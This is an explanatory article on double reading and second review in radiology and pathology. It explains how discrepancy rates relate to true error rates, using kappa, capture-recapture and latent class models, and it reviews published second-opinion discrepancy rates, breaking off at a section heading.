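# Second opinions and double reading as measures of discrepancy in radiology and pathology

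## What a second reading is and what it counts

A second reading is a new interpretation, usually by another specialist, of a medical image or tissue slide that one specialist has already interpreted. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and CT and MRI scans, call it double reading. Pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, call it second review. Hospitals use second readings to catch mistakes before they harm a patient. Hospitals and researchers also use them to estimate how often specialists are wrong, by counting how often the two readings differ. The practice goes back to the tuberculosis surveys of the 1940s. Using it to measure error has been a problem for about as long, because a difference does not show which reader is wrong and both readers can make the same mistake.

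### The report and who can check it

A radiologist studies the images and writes a report on what looks abnormal, what probably explains it and sometimes what to do next. A pathologist does the same with a thin slice of tissue, and surgeons often rely on that diagnosis to decide whether to operate. Both the report and the diagnosis are judgements. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes the radiologist's report as an opinion formed by weighing evidence and influenced by the patient's history, earlier scans and biases the radiologist may not notice. The important findings on a scan are not marked, and many scans are not clearly normal or abnormal.

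The patient cannot read the scan, and the referring doctor asked for a report because a specialist reads scans better, so neither is well placed to judge it. Surgery or an autopsy sometimes proves a diagnosis, but Brady notes that this is not the usual way to decide whether an error occurred. A report of "normal" tends to end the investigation, so a mistake can go unnoticed until the disease shows itself some other way. Brady cites a study of lung cancers detected by X-ray screening, in which 90% were visible in hindsight on earlier films, in one case 53 months earlier. Pathology is even harder to check from outside, because everyone else usually treats the slide as the proof.

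Radiology and pathology both have a permanent record, so a second reader can examine the same scan or slide years later. A doctor's hands-on examination leaves only notes.

### Discrepancy and error

A discrepancy is a difference between two readings of the same scan or slide, whichever reading is right. An error is a reading that conflicts with what the scan or slide could show of the patient's true condition, so a normal report is not an error if the tumour was too small to appear. Errors include misses, where the reader leaves out a visible abnormality, and overcalls, where the reader reports disease that is not there. Readers can also notice a finding but misinterpret it.

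A major discrepancy is one that would change treatment or prognosis, but studies set the threshold differently, which greatly affects the rate they report. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* grades discrepancies as major, significant or minor. Across 993 scans, there were 18 major, 38 significant and 88 minor discrepancies, so the rate is 1.8% if only major discrepancies count and 14.5% if all three grades do. Missed findings made up 45 of the 56 major and significant discrepancies.

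Authors define "discrepancy" and "error" differently. The review *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* draws much the same distinction as above, in which a discrepancy requires only that two interpretations disagree, while an error also requires a reference standard that shows one of them to be incorrect. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* instead uses "discrepancy" for reasonable differences of opinion and "error" for readings that no expert would defend. Brady reports a third usage, common in radiology, in which an error is a substantial departure from the consensus of one's peers, and calls it loose. One problem with this definition is that a radiologist who spots a faint tumour that all the others overlook has made an error.

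Two readings can disagree because the second reader is wrong, as in this invented case. A woman has a chest X-ray before a hip operation. The first radiologist sees a faint round spot low on the right side, takes it for the shadow of a nipple and reports a normal chest. A colleague who rereads the film reports a possible tumour and recommends a CT scan. The surgeon postpones the operation, and the CT shows clear lungs; the spot was the nipple. Anyone auditing the first radiologist's work before the CT would have logged a major discrepancy and probably called it a miss. Only the CT showed that the first reader was right and the second had overcalled.

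A study can make the mistake of treating the second reading as the truth. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, a study of 169 children treated for pneumonia or a related infection, uses the second reading as its gold standard. The second reader saw abnormalities on six of the 46 films that the first reader had called normal, and these six were counted as "false negatives". Another 14 films, which the first reader had called abnormal and the second reader called normal, were counted as "false positives". The comparison could not detect any errors by the second reader. Walter and Irwig, writing on what to do when no error-free measurement exists, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates calculated for everybody else.

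### Ways to arrange a second reading

"Double reading" covers several practices. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) sorts them by who reads second, what that person knows and who settles disagreements.

A second reading done before the hospital issues the report can still change what the report recommends for the patient. One done weeks later mostly measures performance, although a serious finding can still lead to a correction.

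In a blinded reading, the second reader does not know the first reader's conclusion. Geijer and Geijer list blinded rereading by a second specialist as a research method, while in ordinary clinical work the second specialist usually has the first report. Knowing what later happened to the patient also affects the reading. Brady cites a review of old mammograms from women later found to have breast cancer, in which blinded reviewers found evidence of cancer in 41%, compared with 75% for reviewers who knew of the later findings.

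Then there is the choice of reader. A peer has similar training and experience; a subspecialist concentrates on one part of the body, such as the brain or the liver, and may see things that a general radiologist would not. Discrepancies with a subspecialist therefore mix ordinary slips with differences in knowledge. (Specialists also check the reports of doctors in training, which Geijer and Geijer leave out of their review because its purpose is partly teaching.)

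A department can reread all its cases, a random sample or cases chosen for rereading. In two Norwegian CT studies in Geijer and Geijer's review, the first radiologist chose which scans a colleague should reread, and the reviewers note that these were probably the harder ones. Peer-review scoring, in which colleagues grade one another's past readings on a fixed scale, uses a sample. Some schemes start with a sample and expand it. In the tuberculosis trial *Rapid molecular testing or chest X-ray or tuberculin skin testing*, two experts reread about a tenth of the chest films without knowing the local clinic's reading, and reread all of a clinic's films if agreement on the sample was poor.

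When the readings differ, somebody has to decide what counts as the result. Screening programmes can use an either-reader rule, under which one positive reading is enough to call the patient back. The two readers can also sit together and reach a consensus. In arbitration, a third reader rules on the specific point in dispute. Geijer and Geijer also describe pseudo-arbitration, in which the third reader interprets the images without knowing what the other two disagreed about and casts the deciding vote.

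The results of double reading depend on how the two readings are combined. In a Dutch study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays, which Geijer and Geijer summarise, single readers had a sensitivity of 33% (the share of cancers they found) and a specificity of 92% (the share of cancer-free patients they cleared). Two independent readers together reached 46% and 87%. They found more cancers but raised more false alarms, as expected when a finding by either reader counts. Two readers working by consensus reached 37% and 92%, close to the results for single readers. An American study from 1978 tested various ways of combining eight radiologists' readings of 100 chest X-rays. Pseudo-arbitration did best, cutting errors by 37%.

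### The tuberculosis films of the 1940s

The case for two readers came out of a study comparing types of X-ray film. By the mid-1940s health services were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, often on miniature film, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of film worked best. Carl Birkelo and colleagues published the comparison in 1947. Later that year their statistician, Yerushalmy, reworked the data in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947) to compare the films without treating any type as the standard.

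The team X-rayed about 1,200 people at one Veterans Administration institution with four techniques in succession, from a 35-mm miniature to the standard 14-by-17-inch celluloid film. Five radiologists and chest specialists first met to agree on terms, then read every set independently. Two to three months later, they read the celluloid films again.

The readers differed far more than the film types did. Of the same 1,256 celluloid films, one reader marked fewer than 60 as suggesting tuberculosis and another marked 100. One specialist, whom Yerushalmy calls reader N, missed between 24% and 30% of the cases he had marked on celluloid when he read the other three film types, which at first seemed to show that those types were inferior. But his first reading of the celluloid films missed 22% of the cases he called positive on his second, so most of the apparent weakness of the cheaper films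 came from his own inconsistency.

To compare the films fairly, Yerushalmy needed to know who had signs of tuberculosis, but he could learn this only from the same readers looking at the same films, a problem he called "a vicious circle". He therefore pooled all 20 readings of each person (five readers, four film types) and counted as positive the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings. By that standard, none of the four techniques was better than the others. The method works well for ranking films but is weaker for identifying true cases, because a lesion that most of the readers missed on most of the films counts as absent. Yerushalmy accepted that the majority rule had probably excluded some true cases.

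Birkelo and colleagues recommended that at least two people independently read every film in mass surveys. The radiologist Henry Garland extended this work in 1949. In *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, a history of the period, Lysen (2023) summarizes the two reports as finding that readers disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier verdicts in about 20%. For the verdict "positive or negative", these are presumably percentages of the films that somebody had called positive, rather than of all the films. No reader marked more than 100 of the 1,256 celluloid films as positive, so two readers could have differed on at most 200, or 16%.

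Later papers repeat Garland's figure but describe it differently. Shore (2007), in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, gives it as a 30% rate of disagreement among experienced radiologists. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, give it as a 33% error rate on films that contained an abnormality. That rate was measured against the consensus of a group of experts, so it is an error rate only if the consensus was correct.

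Both also report a much lower figure, around 4%, for the mix of normal and abnormal cases that radiologists meet in practice. Much of the gap comes from using different denominators. If 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal and a reader misses 30 of them, the misses make up 30% of the abnormal films but 3% of all films. Ten overcalls among the normal films would bring the overall error rate to 4%.

Double reading still spread slowly. Lysen quotes two British radiologists who complained in 1955 that their country neglected the advice. Lysen suggests several reasons. Double reading could nearly double the work, and radiologists resisted giving the extra reading to cheaper staff without medical degrees. The statistical model also assumed that the two readings were independent, but doctors remembered doubtful films for months and preferred to settle them by talking. Researchers found that joint discussion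 reduced inconsistency more than separate readings did. But this is weak evidence that discussion made readings more accurate, since two people who talk until they agree will show fewer discrepancies whether or not they are right.

### Cohen's kappa

Two readers who each call most films normal will agree on most films even if neither looks carefully. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement the readers reached beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Prevalence of Abnormal Radiological Findings in Health Care Workers* provides a real example, in which two trained readers decided whether each of 330 chest films belonged in the category "normal X-ray":

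| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: yes | 98 | 8 |
| Reader 1: no | 9 | 215 |

The readers agreed on 313 films, or 94.8%. Reader 1 answered yes 106 times and reader 2 answered yes 107 times, and two people answering yes that often at random would agree on about 56.3% of films. Kappa is therefore (94.8 − 56.3) / (100 − 56.3), or 0.88, which is "almost perfect" on a common verbal scale. But kappa depends on the question. When the comparison included all the diagnostic categories, the readers disagreed on 43 of the same films instead of 17, and kappa fell to 0.78.

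Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, two readers of children's chest films in Kenya agreed 96% of the time on whether image quality was adequate, but kappa was 0.15. Nearly all the images were adequate, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement.

None of this arithmetic involves the patient's condition. Suppose ten of the 98 films that both readers called normal actually showed a lesion. The table would stay the same and kappa would still be 0.88, but each reader would have made ten errors that the comparison could not reveal. A case that both readers get wrong in the same way is a shared error.

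High agreement can also hide one reader's failures. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* compares local radiologists in Chinese township health centres with an expert panel on 3,705 chest X-rays. They agreed about active tuberculosis on 97.9% of the X-rays, but the local radiologists found only 25 of the 76 people whom the panel judged to have the disease.

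## How a discrepancy rate relates to the error rate

Very different error rates can produce the same discrepancy rate. This is easiest to see with a yes-or-no reading, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", where a short formula connects the two rates.

### Two readers and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two readers interpret the same scans, and each scan has two possible answers, only one of which is right. If both readers are right or both are wrong, they have given the same answer. A discrepancy therefore appears only when exactly one reader is wrong.

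Call the readers' error rates e₁ and e₂, and let b be the share of scans on which both are wrong. The first reader errs alone on e₁ − b of the scans and the second errs alone on e₂ − b, which gives:

discrepancy rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The value of b depends on how often the two readers' errors fall on the same scans. If the errors were independent, b would be e₁ × e₂, just as the chance of rolling two sixes is 1/6 × 1/6. The error correlation, r, adds any overlap beyond that:

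b = e₁·e₂ + r·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

When r is 0, the overlap is no more than chance would produce. When r is 1, the readers err on exactly the same scans, which is possible only if their error rates are equal. For two readers with the same error rate e, the formulas combine into:

discrepancy rate = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

In a hypothetical example, two pairs of readers each read 10,000 scans. The readers in the first pair rarely err, and their errors are independent. Those in the second pair err five times as often, but both readers mostly err on the same scans.

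| | Error rate 2%, r = 0 | Error rate 10%, r = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each reader | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 804 |
| Only the first wrong | 196 | 196 |
| Only the second wrong | 196 | 196 |
| Discrepancies | 392 | 392 |

Both pairs have a discrepancy rate of 3.9%, so no one could distinguish them by their discrepancies alone. A correlation of 0.78 is high, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the same 3.9% is consistent with readers who err about 4.1% of the time, twice as often as the independent pair.

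A discrepancy rate sets a minimum for the error rate. In every discrepancy, one reader is wrong, so the average of the two readers' error rates must be at least half the discrepancy rate, or just under 2% here. The discrepancy rate sets no useful maximum, because both readers could be wrong on any scan where they agree.

When there are more than two possible answers, such as three tumour grades, two readers can both be wrong and still disagree. The discrepancy rate then includes some double errors, but it misses those where both readers pick the same wrong grade.

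### Counting every discrepancy against the first reader

Quality programmes often treat a discrepancy as an error by the first reader. This counts scans on which only the second reader was wrong and misses scans on which both were wrong. The discrepancy rate is therefore higher than the first reader's error rate if the second reader alone was wrong more often than both were, and lower if both were wrong more often.

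If two readers each err on 10% of scans, and their errors are independent, they share errors on 1% of scans and each errs alone on 9%. They therefore disagree on 18%. Counting every disagreement as the first reader's error gives a measured error rate of 18%, almost double the true rate. The measured rate falls as the readers' errors become more correlated. It matches the true rate at a correlation of about 0.44 and falls to 3.9% at 0.78.

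Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, measured the overstatement in a computer simulation, where they could set the true error rates. Each simulated scan had a true grade of 0, 1 or 2, which could stand for a normal, partly torn or completely torn knee ligament. Each of 100 simulated radiologists graded 17% of scans wrongly. Reviewers with error rates of 13%, 17% or 22% then reread 90 scans per radiologist.

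When every discrepancy counted as the radiologist's error, the median measured error rate was 9.4 percentage points too high, about 26% instead of 17%. The 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 18.8 points, so the method overstated nearly every radiologist's error rate. When all reviewers had an error rate of 22%, the median excess rose to 15 points. Äijö and colleagues also estimated how often each reader was right in particular kinds of discrepancy. When the radiologist reported grade 0 and the reviewer grade 1, the reviewer was right in 60% of cases, the radiologist in 34%, and neither in 6%.

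These results depend on the reviewers erring independently of the radiologists, as they did in the simulation. According to the statistical supplement, *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2023), the simulation picks a scan's true grade and then draws each reading separately, so all scans of the same grade are equally hard. Grade 1 scans are harder than grade 0 scans (the radiologists get 29% of them wrong, compared with 7%), so the readers' errors are slightly correlated (about 0.07, going by the supplement's error tables). Real scans of the same grade vary in difficulty, so a real review programme would probably overstate errors by less than the simulated one did, and might understate them.

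Äijö and colleagues propose a correction called the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate. Three reviewers each reread the same 300 scans, and a statistical model uses their pattern of agreement to estimate how likely each kind of discrepancy is to be a real error by the first reader. The remaining scans get one review each, and each discrepancy counts as a fraction of an error. In the simulation, the corrected rate was 0.6 points too low, while a majority vote of three reviewers gave a rate 2.9 points too high. However, the correction relies on readers making errors independently, and the researchers built that independence into their simulated readers, so the simulation could not show how well the correction works when readers share errors.

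### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for cancers, with two readers in place of the two catches. Let n₁₁ be the number of cancers that both readers found, n₁₀ the number that only the first found, and n₀₁ the number that only the second found. The estimated number that both missed is:

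n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁

Suppose two radiologists separately read the same set of CT scans, and biopsies confirm 95 of the cancers they report. Both readers found 60 of these, the first alone found 20, and the second alone found 15. The first reader found 60 of the 75 cancers that the second reader found, or 80%. If the first reader was just as good at finding the cancers that the second reader missed, then the 80 cancers the first reader found are 80% of the total. The total is then 100, and both readers missed five (20 × 15 / 60).

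Goldberg and Wittes brought the method to medical screening in 1978. They used it to estimate how many early breast cancers both mammography and physical examination had missed, according to Walter and Irwig. Epidemiologists also use it for incomplete records. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of cases in the Belgian region of Wallonia in 2012, starts from the same formula to estimate how many patients neither of two sources had recorded.

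The method works only if every reported cancer is real, which is why the biopsies matter in the example, and if the readers miss cancers independently. If the second reader has seen the first report, the misses are no longer independent, because any influence from the report changes the overlap. Even with blinded reading, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose both radiologists had overlooked the same 40 faint cancers instead of five. The three counts would still be 60, 20 and 15, and the formula would still give five. But there would be 135 cancers in all, and the first reader would have found 59% of them instead of 80%.

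### Why hard cases create shared errors

Readers can make the same errors without conferring, because some cases are harder than others. In a hypothetical set of 200 cancers, 100 are obvious and 100 are faint. Each of two readers finds 90% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the faint ones. Within each group, whether one reader finds a cancer has no bearing on whether the other does.

| | Both find | Only the first finds | Only the second finds | Both miss |
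|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 obvious cancers | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 faint cancers | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| All 200 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Each reader misses 80 of the 200 cancers, or 40%. If those misses were independent, both readers would miss the same 32 cancers. They both miss 50, because most of the misses are among the faint cancers, and the correlation between their errors is 0.375. Capture-recapture on the bottom row gives an estimate of 30 × 30 / 90, or 10 cancers missed by both. It also gives an estimate that each reader finds 75% of the cancers, when the true figure is 60%.

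Walter and Irwig make the same point about diagnosis in general. Some patients are easy to classify and others have borderline disease, especially when the disease comes in degrees and the reader has to answer yes or no. They add that clinicians with similar training are likely to make similar errors on the same patients. Both effects make readers agree more often than independent readers would, so any method that assumes independence underestimates their errors.

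One remedy is to group the cases by difficulty. In the table, the formula is exact within each row (9 × 9 / 81 = 1 and 21 × 21 / 9 = 49). A real study could group cancers by size, but two tumours of the same size can still differ in how visible they are. Smaller groups also give less precise estimates.

Another approach is to allow for the correlation in the formula. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, studied screening in which doctors fully investigate only the people who are positive on at least one of two tests. They found that the data often contradicted the assumption that the tests are independent. Their modified estimators did better than the usual ones in several screening studies where the researchers knew everyone's true condition. But the modified estimators still assume that the two tests are linked equally strongly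 in people with and without the disease. For two radiologists, this would mean that their tendency to miss the same tumours is as strong as their tendency to raise the same false alarms, and there is no general reason to expect that.

### Latent class models

Capture-recapture estimates only misses, but a latent class model can also estimate overcalls. It treats each patient's true condition as unknown, or "latent", and estimates the error rates and prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) that best fit the readings.

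Readings by two readers in one group of patients are not enough to estimate each reader's error rates. The readings fill a two-by-two table, which contains three independent numbers once the total is fixed. But there are five unknowns: a miss rate and an overcall rate for each reader, plus the prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, addressed this by adding a second population with a different prevalence. This adds three independent numbers and only one unknown, the second prevalence, which makes six numbers for six unknowns.

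Suppose that two radiologists look for pneumonia on the chest X-rays of 1,000 hospital patients and 1,000 patients at a local clinic.

| | Both say yes | Only the first says yes | Only the second says yes | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 325 | 125 | 125 | 425 |
| Clinic | 73 | 97 | 97 | 733 |

These counts fit a prevalence of 50% at the hospital and 10% at the clinic, with each reader missing 20% of pneumonias and overcalling 10% of the other chests. At the hospital, for example, both readers would say yes for 320 of the 500 patients with pneumonia (0.8 × 0.8 × 500) and for 5 of the 500 without it (0.1 × 0.1 × 500), a total of 325. The only other solution is a mirror image in which both readers are wrong more often than right. Having two populations helps because the discrepancies come mostly from overcalls at the clinic (162 of 194) and mostly from misses at the hospital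 (160 of 250).

This works only if the readers' error rates are the same in both places. That is doubtful for pneumonia, because hospital patients may have more advanced disease that is easier to see. Walter and Irwig describe a similar problem with a test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection. One researcher expected the test to miss fewer cases where the disease was common, because people there would tend to have heavier infections.

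The errors must also be independent of each other among patients with the same true condition. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less plausible for two radiologists reading the same X-ray. Because the method estimates six unknowns from six numbers, no data are left to test the assumption.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The close match is encouraging, although these patients came from the same sanatorium study. The result of a skin test also depends on the size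 of a swelling on the arm, which leaves less to judgement than reading a scan.

### What a third reader adds

If a third reader also reads every scan, a second population is unnecessary. Three yes-or-no readings can form eight patterns, which supply seven independent numbers, matching the number of unknowns. Walter and Irwig applied such a model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently judged whether each man had thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

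Under the model, an estimated 5.4% of the men had thickening, and the three readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. Yet the first and third readers differed on only 67 films, a discrepancy rate of 4.0%, because most of the films were normal. The miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

The second reader appears to be the least accurate of the three, but Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may have used different criteria. The results are also consistent with the other two readers making the same errors. Their agreement would make both look accurate, and could make a more accurate reader who disagrees with them look worse.

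Adding many more readers does not remove this problem. Fanshawe, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information*, analysed 24,177 grades that 732 pathologists gave to 52 breast tumour samples. One of their measures was how often a pathologist agreed with the consensus on each sample. This measure can identify a pathologist who grades differently from everyone else but, like Yerushalmy's majority rule, it misses cases that most readers got wrong.

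Arbitration is a poor way to estimate error rates, though it may be a sensible way to settle a patient's diagnosis. The third reader never sees the errors that the first two readers share. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference, advises against the equivalent procedure for diagnostic tests because it produces biased estimates.

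With a fourth reader, the data provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so statisticians can check whether a model that assumes independence fits. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well such checks work. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of test accuracy, prevalence, correlation strength and number of patients.

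The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the data sets but identified the correlated pair of tests in only 10% to 12%. They flagged the two independent tests far more often, in 50% to 65%. The model also overstated the share of diseased patients that the correlated tests found, typically by about nine percentage points and in some data sets by around 40. A hospital that used these checks on four radiologists could easily suspect the wrong two of sharing errors.

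### Checking a sample against the truth

Researchers can sometimes compare a latent class model's estimates with known true answers. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, gives an example with three hearing tests on 666 people. According to a reference standard, the tests missed 34%, 38% and 25% of people with impaired hearing. The model's estimates were 16%, 24% and 10%. Its estimates of false alarms were also too low. The first test wrongly flagged 40% of people with normal hearing, but the model's estimate was 13%.

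In an example from outside medicine, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about poor grades in three differently worded questions. University records showed that 26% of those who had received a D or an F answered the first question wrongly, but a latent class model estimated only 2%. Presumably, graduates who had forgotten a bad grade or did not want to admit it often gave the same wrong answer to all three questions, and the model could not distinguish them from graduates who had never had one. Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, shows that such underestimates are to be expected under a wide range of conditions. The model in effect defines the unknown condition in the way that makes the tests look most accurate.

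Statisticians can build correlated errors into these models, but they have to choose what form the correlation takes. According to a summary from NIH, the US medical research agency, Dodd and Albert showed that the estimates depend on this choice and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which choice is right. In a follow-up paper, they found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the choice.

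The two pairs of readers from the start of this section show why a small sample can help so much. Each pair agreed on 9,608 of their 10,000 scans. Suppose someone picks 200 of each pair's agreed scans at random and finds out what each patient really had. The expected number of shared errors in the sample is close to zero for the pair who err 2% of the time and about 17 for the pair who err 10% of the time.

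The sample has to include scans that both readers called normal, and often the only way to check those is to wait and see which patients develop the disease. Someone then has to judge whether the disease was visible on the original scan, which is itself another reading.

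## Second review of pathology slides

When a patient with cancer moves to another hospital for treatment, the slides usually go too, and a pathologist there reads them again. Published rates of major discrepancies from these second reviews range from about 1% of cases to 17%, and are higher for some tumours. Much of that variation has little to do with how often the first pathologists were wrong.

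### How outside slides get a second reading

The treating hospital asks the first laboratory for the slides. The laboratory often also sends its report and the paraffin blocks, the wax-embedded tissue from which technicians cut the slides. A pathologist at the treating hospital reads the slides, orders extra stains if they might help and writes a new report. *Outside Case Review of Surgical Pathology for Referred Patients* (Swapp, Aubry and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Mayo Clinic does this before its doctors evaluate or treat the patient.

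Someone then compares the two diagnoses and grades any difference. In *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital*, Dey, Lali and colleagues (2022) sorted cases at Tata Medical Center, a cancer hospital in Kolkata, into four groups: agreement; a second diagnosis that made the first more precise, for instance by naming the type of lymphoma; a minor discrepancy that did not affect treatment; and a major discrepancy that could have led to serious mistakes in treatment.

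As in everyday double reading in radiology, the second pathologist usually has the first report, which makes it easier to agree with a doubtful diagnosis. The second pathologist may also have evidence that the first lacked. In a Spanish series of 259 women with gynaecological cancer, Minig, Bosch and colleagues (2019) report in *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* that 182 cases needed immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins. If a new stain changes the diagnosis, the hospital records a discrepancy, even though the first pathologist may have read the original slide as well as anyone could.

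The first laboratory sometimes sends the second pathologist only some of the slides. Minig and colleagues cite a comparison in which reviewers disagreed with the first diagnosis in 12% of 468 cases when they received selected slides and in 18% of 128 cases when they received all the slides.

Hospital policy requires some second reviews. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, lists three other reasons for one: the first pathologist is unsure, the clinician doubts the diagnosis, or the patient does. Reviews done for these reasons involve more doubtful cases, so they produce more discrepancies than routine review of every referred patient's slides.

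The Association of Directors of Anatomic and Surgical Pathology, a mainly American body, recommended such a rule in the 1990s. Many hospitals adopted it, but *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* describes practice as variable. It suggests that workload, cost, worry about delaying treatment and doubts about the reviews' value discouraged some hospitals.

The Association later wrote a broader guideline with the College of American Pathologists. *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2016) recommends that pathologists set up procedures for reviewing selected cases, review them promptly and track the results. Its panel rated the evidence as low in quality, mainly because few studies had tracked patient outcomes. An update, the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), rates the evidence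 as moderate and makes strong recommendations for having review procedures and for timely review. Ideally, an independent pathologist with at least as much expertise as the first would review the case before the first diagnosis becomes final. Outside slides cannot be reviewed that early because the first laboratory has already issued its report, but they can still be reviewed before treatment.

### Rates from the referral hospitals

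Kronz, Westra and Epstein (1999), in *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital*, counted 86 changed diagnoses (1.4%) among 6,171 consecutive cases at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore between April 1995 and December 1996. They included only changes that would greatly alter treatment or prognosis, and excluded changes of grade or stage. Most of the 86 were switches between benign and malignant or between very different tumours.

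MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had a major discrepancy rate of 6.2%, more than four times as high. Its subspecialists reviewed 2,718 cases in September 2011 and disagreed with the first report in 25% of them. *Second-opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism that helps reduce error* (Middleton et al., 2013) classed 509 of the disagreements as minor and 169 as major because they could have affected the patient's care.

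*Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review* (Farooq, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2021) covered all 4,239 second-opinion cases from 2018 at the Medical College of Wisconsin. Of these, 42 had a major discrepancy that changed the patient's management, and 156 had one that did not. In Kolkata, Dey and colleagues found major discrepancies in 117 of 700 cases in 2021.

| Series | Cases | Major discrepancies | What counted as major |
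|---|---|---|---|
| Kronz and colleagues, Baltimore | 6,171 | 1.4% | Large change in treatment or prognosis; grade and stage excluded |
| Farooq and colleagues, Wisconsin | 4,239 | 4.7% | Any major change of diagnosis |
| The same | 4,239 | 1.0% | Only those that changed management |
| Middleton and colleagues, Houston | 2,718 | 6.2% | Change that could affect care |
| Minig and colleagues, Valencia | 259 | 6.9% | Change in planned treatment |
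| Dey and colleagues, Kolkata | 700 | 17% | Possible serious error in treatment, including wrong lymphoma grade |

The two Wisconsin rows come from the same readings of the same slides, so the difference between 4.7% and 1.0% is due entirely to different definitions of discrepancy. Prostate biopsies show a similar gap. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites a study in which reviewers disagreed with the original Gleason score, the standard grade for prostate cancer, in 44% of cases, but only 10% of patients would have had different treatment.

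Minor discrepancies are an even looser category. Minig and colleagues counted 69, but in at least 25 of those the first report had not given a tumour grade, so the second pathologist was adding missing information rather than disagreeing with the first.

Differences in definition do not explain the Kolkata rate, because its major discrepancies included 44 cases that one pathologist called benign and the other called malignant. Those cases were 6.3% of all cases reviewed, more than four times the whole Johns Hopkins rate. Dey and colleagues attribute the high rate to wide variation in the quality of diagnostic services in the region. Many of the outside slides came from poorly preserved or badly stained tissue, and some of the laboratories could not do the immunohistochemistry that lymphomas require.

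*Discrepancies in Lymphoma Diagnosis Over the Years* reports that pathologists at a Turkish referral centre agreed with the outside lymphoma diagnosis in only 54.4% of cases over 13 years. The rate of revisions that could change treatment fell from 44.2% in the earlier period to 31.5% in the later one. The paper attributes the high rates partly to the recent arrival of immunohistochemistry in many laboratories and a lack of formal training in blood and lymph node pathology.

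The rate of changed diagnoses also depends on case mix. At Johns Hopkins, it was 5.1% for the female reproductive tract and 0.6% for the lung. If a hospital received only these two kinds of case, in equal numbers, and its reviewers changed diagnoses at those rates, its overall rate would be about 2.9%. If only one case in ten were gynaecological, the overall rate would be about 1%, with no difference in the pathologists' skill.

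The effect of the reviewer's speciality is harder to separate from the other factors. A specialist recognises rare tumours that a general pathologist may see once in a career, but hospitals also tend to assign specialists to the organs where diagnosis is hardest. In a series by Mullin and colleagues of 566 referrals to an oral and maxillofacial pathology unit, the specialists disagreed with the first diagnosis in 51% of cases, and major discrepancies made up 10% of all cases. *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026) lists this series among the evidence for the updated guideline.

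In slides presenting the earlier guideline, the College of American Pathologists (2015) reported a median major discrepancy rate of 5.9% across many studies, with a quarter of the studies below 2.1% and a quarter above 10.5%. The median was 8.0% for studies of a single organ and 3.9% for studies covering several. The College warns against using such rates to compare laboratories, since laboratories define errors differently and some review methods detect more errors than others. It also tells members who ask that it has no threshold for a substandard number of errors.

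### Who was right

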